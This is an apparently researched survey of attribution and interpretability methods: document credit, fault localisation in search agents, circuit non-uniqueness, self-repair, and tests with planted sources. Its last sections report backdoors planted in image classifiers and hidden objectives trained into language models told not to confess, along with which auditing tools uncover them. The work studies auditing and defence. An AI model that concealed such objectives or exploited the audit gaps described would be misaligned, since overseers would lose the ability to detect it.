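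| *a* | *a* with probability 1/2, credited; *b* with probability 1/2, no credit | always *b* |
| *b* | always *a*, credited | always *a* |

Each step satisfies the rule exactly. The document has no effect on the first token. After *a*, the uncredited token is always *b*, which is what the model would have written without the document. After *b*, the model always gives credit, so the rule requires nothing more. Now consider the complete texts:

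| Text | Probability with the document | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | *p*/2, credited | 0 |
| *ab* | *p*/2, no credit | *p* |
| *ba* | 1 − *p*, credited | 1 − *p* |

Only *ab* ever goes uncredited, so among runs without credit, the output is *ab* with probability 1. Without the document, that probability would be *p*. Because *p* can be as small as we like, no fixed ε and δ below 1 cover every case.

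The gap arises because a text without credit can't have started with *b*, even though the document had no effect on the first token. The credit after *b* is also unnecessary, since the model would have written *a* anyway. If the model didn't give that credit, the probabilities of *ab* and *ba* among uncredited texts would each be within a factor of two of their values without the document. The gap would be much smaller, but the rule still wouldn't hold exactly.

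### Adding credit to an existing model

A developer might prefer to keep an existing model and build a wrapper that adds credits to its output. Cohen and Zhang prove that, for some models, the number of queries such a wrapper must make grows exponentially with the length of the output. The result holds under these conditions:

- The wrapper has only black-box access, so it can sample tokens from the model and ask for their probabilities but can't read its internal workings.
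- The wrapper must leave the distribution of texts exactly as it was.
- δ is zero.
- The probability of crediting the document must be within some fixed margin, smaller than 1/2, of the lowest that the rule allows.

The proof uses a model that contains a secret string of ℓ bits. The model writes random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely, until the text so far is exactly the secret string. Suppose the document then lowers the probability that the next bit is 0 from 50 to 5 per cent. The secret string followed by 0 becomes a tenth as likely as it would be without the document. If ε is also zero, this text must be as common among the uncredited texts as it would be without the document. That is possible only if at most a tenth of texts are uncredited, so the wrapper has to credit the document in at least 90 per cent of runs, even though the document almost never affects the output.

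If the prompt contains a bit that doesn't match the secret string, the document can't affect the output, so the wrapper must give it no credit. Anyone with such a wrapper could find the string one bit at a time, by trying 0 and 1 and keeping whichever still gets the document credited. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about ℓ log ℓ steps, while finding the string by querying the original model takes about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> queries. The wrapper must therefore make at least about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> / (ℓ log ℓ) queries to the model, which is around 10<sup>27</sup> for a 100-bit string.

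This obstacle is computational, but it may reflect the definition more than ordinary models. Cohen and Zhang themselves question a rule that requires frequent credit for a document with almost no effect. A positive δ would let the wrapper ignore such rare events, but whether it would also reduce the number of queries needed is an open question. It is also unknown what happens if the wrapper may slightly change the distribution of texts, though Cohen and Zhang conjecture that a similar bound still holds if the permitted change shrinks fast enough as outputs get longer. A wrapper that could read the model's internal workings might also avoid the problem. It would do so for the models in the proof, because anyone who knows the secret string can work out the right credit directly.

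### Errors that start several steps earlier

An agent, meaning a model that acts in steps and uses tools such as a search engine, adds another difficulty. What it reads in one step determines what it looks for in the next, so a wrong fact early on can lead to a wrong answer much later.

Checking reasoning steps in order doesn't reliably find where an error started. A step can follow from everything before it but fail to support the next one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking steps only against earlier ones can't always find the first such failure. The original mistake may come even earlier, so the paper's method also compares several possible origins, using rewritten steps as evidence.

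In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) created errors whose origin they knew. They gave agents questions that took two or three rounds of searching. They stopped an agent after a chosen round, changed one fact in the documents it had found, and let it continue. In one example, the agent had to name the president of the country that set up a truth commission with Indonesia. In the second round, they changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison", and the agent ended by saying its sources didn't give the president's name.

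Agents often recovered by searching again, since the original documents were still available. They answered correctly in about 70 per cent of cases when the fault was in the first or second round, but only 27 per cent when it was in the third. Pothuru and colleagues then tested four ways of locating the fault in the runs that still failed:

| Method | Fault in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
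| Choose the first round whose documents lack the final answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Have another language model read the record | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair one round and keep the later ones | 88% | 59% | not tested |
| Repair one round and rerun the later ones | 92% | 14% | not tested |

The perfect score in the first row means little, because this method chose the first round almost regardless of where the fault was. Early documents usually lack the final answer even when nothing has gone wrong.

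The two repair methods try the rounds in order and attribute the fault to the first one whose repair produces the right answer. One method leaves the later rounds unchanged, so they may still contain the consequences of the fault, and repairing its true origin may not restore the answer. The other has the agent rerun the later rounds, so repairing a round without the fault can appear to work. For example, if the fault is in round 2, starting again from round 1 gives the agent another chance to search in round 2. It may now find the correct document, and the method then attributes the fault to round 1. This probably explains much of the fall from 92 to 14 per cent.

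When the fault was in the second round, keeping the later rounds scored 59 per cent and the language model scored 49 per cent, but with only 51 failed runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. All four methods had access to the right answer, which someone investigating a real failure often lacks. Because the agents chose their words partly at random, some runs might have failed without any fault. The researchers have not yet run the control that would measure this, in which an agent stops and resumes with nothing changed.

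### Auditing what an agent did

Successful actions may also need explaining. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a customer's booking. An auditor might want to know which policy allowed the cancellation, or where the agent got the booking number. The permission came from the policy and the number came from the customer's original request, so a single ranking of influences on the action would mix the answers to two different questions.

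Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, make the auditor's question part of the task. They assembled 1,396 questions about simulated agents' actions. The questions cover which policy was behind an action, where a detail such as a booking number came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. Each question has one marked source in the record of the agent's conversation and tool use.

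The method doesn't need access to the agent's model, which companies often keep private. It gives the record to small open models and compares the action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as proceeding without that booking number. It then measures how sensitive these models' preference between the two actions is to each part of the record, and gives extra weight to parts that resemble the question.

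A combination of three small models identified the marked source for 64.5 per cent of the test questions, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that Liu and colleagues asked directly. When they kept the record and the action the same but changed the question, the original source fell in the ranking and the source for the new question rose.

Unlike the results of the fault experiments, these percentages measure agreement with an annotated record. A language model proposed the marked sources and people checked them, but nobody removed a source to see whether the agent would have acted differently. Liu and colleagues say their traces are "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation". The method also measures what the small models are sensitive to, which may differ from what the agent's own model responded to.

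An audit can establish that a policy permitted an agent to cancel a customer's booking and that the agent had the policy in its record. The agent might still have cancelled only because the customer asked. To find out whether the policy affected the decision, the auditor would have to rerun the agent without the policy, several times if the agent's choices are partly random.

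## Does a circuit found inside a network show how the network works?

Researchers can test the components inside a network by removing or changing them and rerunning the model. They use these tests to look for a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that carries out some behaviour. Many different circuits can pass the same tests, but researchers often present the one they find as the way the network does the task.

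### Finding a circuit and scoring it

The main components of a language model are attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block is a group of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. Each component reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with an edge wherever one component reads what another has added. GPT-2 small, an old model that many of these studies use, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges.

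A favourite test is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To see which components matter, researchers use activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs:

1. A clean run on the original prompt, which records what every component produces.
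2. A corrupted run on a prompt without the relevant information, such as one with the names changed.
3. A patched run, which swaps one component's output from one run into the other while the rest of the model responds as usual.

Swapping a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the model needed the component, while restoring a clean value in the corrupted run, as in the "Ottawa" experiment, tests whether the component is enough.

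*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC, from 2023, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. Faster methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients, or use training to learn which edges to keep.

Researchers then score how faithful the circuit is. Let *m* be the margin, meaning the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. In the version that Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use in *Matryoshka Attribution*, components outside the circuit take their values from the corrupted run:

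faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(no components)] / [*m*(whole model) − *m*(no components)]

If the margin is 3 for the whole model, −1 when every component is corrupted and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3/4.

The public benchmark MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and reports the area under the curve. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would score about 1. Arora and colleagues' method leads the table with 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95. The leading method's circuits must therefore give the right answer a far larger margin than the model does, rather than matching the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the margin has no upper limit, and add a measure based on how often the circuit favours the right answer.

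Scores also depend on which connections stay switched on during the test. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, while others keep only the connections the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can seem to work because of connections that aren't part of it.

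### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to include *what* algorithm the network used, written as a combination of logic gates, and *where* in the network each gate was.

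Researchers can start by finding where in a network a computation happens, then work out what each part does. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that match the neurons' activity. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total.

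The other strategy starts with "what": researchers choose an algorithm, then look for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both", which needs "A or B" as an intermediate result. The researchers look for neurons that might hold this result. They replace the activity of those neurons with what it would be for a different input, and make the same replacement to the intermediate result in the algorithm. If the outputs always agree, the match is perfect. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

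Interventions on single nodes ruled out all but one explanation in the network with two pathways, but here they left many. One likely reason is that this test intervenes only on neurons that the explanation includes, so it can't show what the other neurons do. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out.

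The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond the fourth made no significant difference.

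The obstacle in these experiments is identifiability. The researchers had enough computing power to check the candidate circuits, but the tests didn't narrow them down to one. Large networks add a further obstacle, because listing all the candidates would take too much computation. Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

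### Many circuits in language models

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 using a search that penalized reusing edges. They found two circuits for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges in the two. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. When the researchers collected 20 circuits, only 11 edges were in all of them.

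Even the most widely shared edges were not individually necessary. Starting from those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that runs from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. By itself, this circuit is right 86.7 per cent of the time. Deleting any one of its edges from the full model left the model's accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, so the leave-one-out score for each edge would be close to zero. Deleting any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent.

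These searches rewarded circuits for doing the task, whether or not the model does it that way. A large network may contain many parts that could pick the right name in isolation. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required the circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34 per cent of their edges, up from 6 per cent. They think the stricter requirement mainly preserves edges that have nothing to do with the task. But the increase also suggests that some of the variety arose because the original requirement was easy to meet.

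Circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens in each group were. The circuits looked specialized for rare or common tokens, but their distinctive edges also helped with tokens from other groups. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

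### How much of a group of neurons is necessary?

Researchers often present circuits the way the company Goodfire did in one demonstration. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 particular neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons has little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons must be removed to change an answer like this, and whether removing others would work just as well.

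Yavuz used three smaller models and questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced the activity of different subsets of them with their activity on a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer "flips" if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

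| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The neurons clearly matter, but in no case are all 12 necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer flipped, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, and changing either could flip the answer. These answers therefore have no unique source set among the neurons.

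Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. This makes sense, because when "Scar" is only slightly ahead, a small push is enough, and many groups of neurons can supply one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and calls the result exploratory. The confident cases may also have alternatives among the thousands of neurons outside the chosen 12.

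### Two analysts, one model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who used circuits for this purpose would file the same account. The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, using only options from published work: the search method, what replaces a removed part, the way prompts are corrupted, the measure of success, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed.

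Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of these choices on indirect object identification in GPT-2, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the threshold. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour involved many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, given by 28.5 per cent, was that it involved a few components, mainly in the late layers.

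Agreeing on one choice in advance wouldn't solve the problem. Fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement the most, but only to 59.4 per cent. Disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only whether the early, middle or late layers were responsible. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often than the discovered ones, so the results were not arbitrary.

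The headline figure probably overstates how far careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and their accuracy ranged from 95 per cent down to 51 per cent, about what guessing between two names would achieve. An analyst who checked a circuit's accuracy would presumably reject one that can't do the task.

Mahale also tested Makou and colleagues' suggestion that different circuits do the same thing, by checking whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the same search method, whereas Mahale changed the method. Mahale's result covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model has not yet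 been run.

### When other components make up for a loss

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it was. The researchers who first mapped the circuit for indirect object identification removed the attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, and found that other heads partly took over. *The Hydra Effect* reported similar compensation between the layers of a larger model. Because of this compensation, called self-repair, a small effect from removing a component doesn't prove that the component was unused.

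Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on for this to happen. They studied four models of seven to nine billion weights as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of the core's signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value it would have for the opposite statement. They found that the contribution of a later component *r* to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

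*E*<sub>*r*</sub>(λ) = own<sub>*r*</sub> + γ<sub>*r*</sub>λ

The term own<sub>*r*</sub> doesn't depend on the core, and γ<sub>*r*</sub> is how strongly the component responds to the core. If γ<sub>*r*</sub> is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal even in the intact model.

Suppose the core adds 3 to the margin, a counterweight with own<sub>*r*</sub> = 0 and γ<sub>*r*</sub> = −1 takes away 1, and everything else adds 5, for a total of 7. If we neutralize the core, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, so it contributes 0 and the margin falls to 5. Because the margin drops by only 2 although the core was adding 3, an observer might think that some backup had supplied the missing 1.

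Of 81 later components the core could influence, 68 responded reliably to its strength, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the effects at three strengths also predicted the effects at other strengths fairly well. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. But in the larger models they studied only a true-or-false judgement, and the straight-line relationship holds only within the range of signals the models normally produce.

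The counterweight account may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads, one at a time, from a Pythia model. Heads that suppress copied tokens relaxed their suppression almost completely, much as the account predicts. The backup heads also responded more strongly, but cutting only the direct links from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce this increase, so the backups must have been responding partly to changes that reached them by other routes.

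### What an effect entitles researchers to claim

The effect of removing a component is well defined once researchers specify the prompts, what replaces the component and how they measure the output. Self-repair doesn't make that measurement wrong, because the effect includes the response of everything downstream. But the measurement doesn't by itself show that the behaviour happens in the component, just as a lamp going out when its power cord is cut doesn't show that the light comes from the cord.

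In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small Qwen3 model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had no effect. The result was similar on questions that Yavuz hadn't used to select the neurons. But replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the roughly constant signal from these neurons, but there was no evidence that they held information about any particular capital, such as Paris. The usual comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this.

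The ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals helps to match claims to evidence. These examples follow the distinctions that Joshi and colleagues draw:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Activity in this layer predicts refusals | Observation of the activity and the refusals |
| Changing this head's output changes which name the model gives | An intervention, for the kinds of prompt tested |
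| On this prompt, the model would have given another name if this head's output had been different | A counterfactual, with everything else about that run held fixed |
| This is *the* circuit for the task | Evidence that rules out the other circuits |

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching usually doesn't establish a counterfactual, because researchers lack a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. That seems too strict for a single run with no random sampling. Ahmad and colleagues treat the network itself as the causal model, with the prompt as its only outside input, and on that view patching a head does show what would have happened in that run. The objection is stronger when the question involves concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognized it as harmful, researchers first have to establish which activity in the model counts as recognizing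 harm.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. About 53 per cent could be read as stronger than the evidence, for example by stating that a model "encodes" something that a probe had only detected. The share falls to 47 per cent if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as just a naming convention. Language models did most of the classifying. The study measured wording, and most of the underlying findings may be sound.

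### One real mechanism, or whatever works

A realist about mechanisms would say that the network carries out one computation. Its weights are fixed and every step can be inspected, so if two explanations really conflict, at least one is wrong. On this view, the thousands of explanations for XOR show that the tests are too weak. Makou and colleagues found that circuits that looked different shared a mechanism, which is the best support for this position from real language models.

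A pragmatist judges an explanation by what people can do with it. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a version of this view in a 2025 essay and recommended measuring progress by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. They also recount a dispute over a method that searches for an algorithm inside a network. Critics warned that the method's interventions might activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent how the network normally works. Defenders answered, in part, that the explanation still let them predict and control the network.

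The realist's best reply is that an explanation that works now may fail later. Joshi and colleagues describe edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. An explanation's success on a practical task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if we can rule out rival explanations that would pass the same task and then fail.

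The pragmatist can answer that choosing between two explanations affects predictions only if they predict different results for some experiment that someone could run. Researchers can then run that experiment without first deciding whether there is one true mechanism. In a large network, nobody can list all the competing explanations, so insisting on a unique one could mean never accepting any.

Joshi and colleagues take a position between these. They want researchers to identify what all the surviving explanations have in common and claim only that. The core edges that Makou and colleagues found in most of their circuits are an example. Such a claim is weaker than "this is the mechanism", but it doesn't depend on which circuit the search returned.

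For some purposes, a circuit is useful only if different analyses agree on it. If one report traces a model's behaviour to the early layers and another traces it to the late layers, a regulator can't rely on either, even if each circuit helped its analyst predict the model. Mahale therefore proposes that providers state what share of the defensible analyses support their claim. The standards in the study ranged from 80 to 95 per cent, and the most popular claim about GPT-2 had the support of 41.1 per cent of the analyses.

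## How can researchers tell when the true sources have been recovered?

An ordinary output comes with no record of its true sources, so analysts who all name the same circuit could all be wrong. Retraining the model without a suspected source can show whether that source contributed to the output, but researchers can do this only for the few sources they think to remove and have the resources to test. Agreement between attribution methods doesn't settle the matter either, because the methods may share a mistake.

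Researchers can test an attribution method by planting something with a known effect in the input, the training data or the model, then checking whether the method finds it. They have done this with hints in multiple-choice questions and with faults injected into search agents. How much such a test proves depends on whether the planted item caused the output or is only the closest match to it.

### Networks that compute a known formula

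In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) trained small neural networks to compute logical formulas such as (*x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>) AND *x*<sub>3</sub>. Each network had 12 yes-or-no inputs, but its formula used only 3 to 10 of them. Twelve such inputs allow only 4,096 cases, and the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy. An input that the formula doesn't use therefore can't change the answer, and the inputs that matter are causes by construction.

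How much credit each input deserves still depends on the definition of cause. An earlier test of this kind counted an input as relevant only if changing it would change the result of the operation it feeds into. By that standard, neither input matters in "true OR true". Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues think both do, so they use the *degree of responsibility*:

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other inputs that have to change before changing this one would change the output. In "true OR true", *k* is 1 and each input's score is 1/2. In "true AND true", *k* is 0 and each input's score is 1.

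A tool can score lower against this answer key even when its calculation is correct. In the earlier case of three documents, where the output was (A AND B) OR C, each document has a responsibility of 1/2 because the output depends on it once one other document is removed. The Shapley values were 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. A tool that computed these values correctly would disagree with the key because Shapley values measure something different from responsibility.

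The table shows how far several tools' scores were from the key for formulas with ten inputs, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

| Tool | Formulas with only AND and OR | Formulas that also allow NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP, a faster approximation | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX had an advantage because it is the researchers' own tool and it estimates responsibility. Shapley values did worse with XOR partly because a "true" input can raise or lower the output, depending on the other input. Integrated gradients has a different weakness, since it depends on how the network behaves at values between yes and no, which the formula doesn't determine.

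These networks are much simpler than most real ones. Their inputs are independent, whereas real inputs such as income and debt are usually correlated. For formulas in which an input appears more than once, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues had to build the answer key by checking every combination, which would be impossible with hundreds of inputs.

### Poisoned images

In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each of the ten classes, using a different pattern for each class. They gave each altered image the label of the next class, so cats were labelled as deer. The trained network labelled almost every cat with the pattern as a deer, and classified ordinary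 images as accurately as before.

For a new picture of a cat with the pattern, the true sources are the 50 poisoned cat images. Each method ranked the training images, and the researchers counted how many of those 50 appeared in each method's top 50.

| Method | Poisoned images found |
|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 100% |
| Similarity of the network's internal activity | 98.5% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% |
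| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

InfoLoss, one of the researchers' own methods, estimates how much more uncertain the prediction would become if a set of training images were missing. It uses a simpler statistical model in place of the network.

The poisoned cats as a group are the cause by construction, because nothing else in the training data links that pattern to deer. Any one of the 50 was probably unnecessary, since the model could have learned the same link from the other 49. No single cat is the unique source, so the test is reasonable not to require finding one.

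The similarity method did well here partly because every training image with a pattern also had a wrong label, so it only had to find images that the network represented similarly. In the experiment that planted wrong answers in Qwen3-8B, a similarity method wrongly selected harmless examples with the same triggers.

Tailor and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary pictures. For each picture, they removed the training images from its class that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and checked whether it now misclassified the picture. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did nearly as well as their own methods and better than similarity. TRAK had been no better than chance at finding the backdoor, so a researcher relying on that test would have rejected a method that was good at finding ordinary images whose removal mattered.

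### Animals labelled as plants

Researchers can also plant a wrong label instead of a hidden pattern. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, labelled some animal photographs as plants and trained a diffusion model on the resulting dataset. They tested whether their method, CADT, could trace pictures generated under the label "plant" to both the mislabelled animals and genuine plants. CADT records how the model's internal activity changes as it removes noise from a picture, and looks for training images that produce similar changes.

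CADT's top-ranked image came from the right group 97.3 per cent of the time for genuine plants and 37.8 per cent of the time for mislabelled animals. When the researchers compared the same recordings using a plain similarity measure instead of CADT's own formula, the rate for animals rose to 53.5 per cent, while the rate for plants fell only to 95.7 per cent.

Unlike the backdoor, this design doesn't reveal the cause of any particular picture. The answer key counts a training image as correct if it belonged to the right group before the relabelling. The mislabelled animals must have affected what the model learned about "plant", but they may have had no effect on a generated picture of a rose. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain the model without those images and generate the picture again.

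Zhang and colleagues ran a retraining experiment with paintings in two styles. Compared with removing the same number of paintings at random, removing one style raised the model's error more on that style than on the other. The result confirms that the paintings in that style mattered as a group, but it can't confirm a ranking of individual paintings. The researchers acknowledge that CADT's scores aren't equivalent to removing an image and retraining.

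### An encyclopedia of things that don't exist

Tracing a fact to its source is hard when it may appear in thousands of places in a language model's training data. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by using invented facts. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia articles, written by language models, about fictional people, places and events. The researchers further trained nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on these articles, then asked the models five short questions about each one. The questions weren't in the training text.

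An attribution method takes the model's answer, and sometimes the question, as input and ranks the documents. It succeeds if a correct document is in the top ten. Paraphrases of the article and new passages written around the same facts both count as correct. FakeWiki also contains *anti-documents*, which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that only matches topics will rank anti-documents highly.

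The researchers also disguised the questions. The table compares a ranker they trained for the task with the best of eleven text-matching methods, chosen separately for each model and question type.

| Type of question | Best text matching | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
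| Indirect, sharing few words with the article | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even the trained ranker usually failed on indirect questions. Some of those failures may be due to the answers, since the ranker would have little useful information if the model had misinterpreted the question.

FakeWiki's answer key lists the documents that best support an answer, so it tests whether a method finds supporting documents more than whether it finds the ones the model learned from. Because the facts are invented, a model that answers correctly almost certainly learned them from the FakeWiki text. But several versions of an article state the same fact, and any one of them might have been enough to teach it. An anti-document could also have helped the model learn an invented name, yet it would still count as a wrong source under the key. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a high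 rank is evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim".

The ranker learned from answers to questions about 80 per cent of the articles, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Nobody has a large set of answers with known sources for a commercial model's real training data. A developer could train a ranker on planted articles and then use it on the real data, but FakeWiki doesn't test whether that works.

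### Strong sources and diffuse ones

A planted source is usually the only thing in the data that could have produced the planted behaviour, but an ordinary output may depend slightly on thousands of sources, as many of Dai and Gifford's generated pictures may have done. Finding 50 images that together create a backdoor is easier than separating thousands of slightly useful images from slightly less useful ones.

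Success on a test with planted sources is good evidence that a method can find similarly concentrated sources, such as poisoned documents, but weak evidence that it can trace an ordinary sentence or picture the model produces, which may not have a small set of sources.

Tests that use planted structure can also overlook false alarms. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a language model that audited clinical prediction networks by querying them. The model reported the structure researchers had planted, but it reported the networks' noise and accidents of training just as faithfully. Checking only for the planted structure would have missed this.

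### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to discover an objective that the company had trained into a language model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies did not.

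This suggests that what investigators can recover depends on what they can query, just as adding interventions ruled out circuits in the small network with two pathways. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which was responsible for its success. The teams may also have differed in skill or luck. Finding a model's general objective is also a different task from finding what caused one reply.

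In *AuditBench*, a larger experiment, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of an open model and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what had been planted. Using only ordinary chat, it made at least one correct guess 35.5 per cent of the time.

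With the most useful extra tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. No tool that read or altered the model's internal activity did as well, and one that pushed the activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes didn't use a tool, couldn't tell its useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess.

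The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Some versions of the model learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The plain-text tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on the versions trained on documents. On those trained on conversations, it did only modestly better than chat, and this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger of their two methods for training the model not to confess. A benchmark that plants behaviour in only one way could make a tool look much better or worse than it is.

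The value of access also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying the networks' size, the number of queries allowed and the amount of access to the audited model. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifier's internals. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit.

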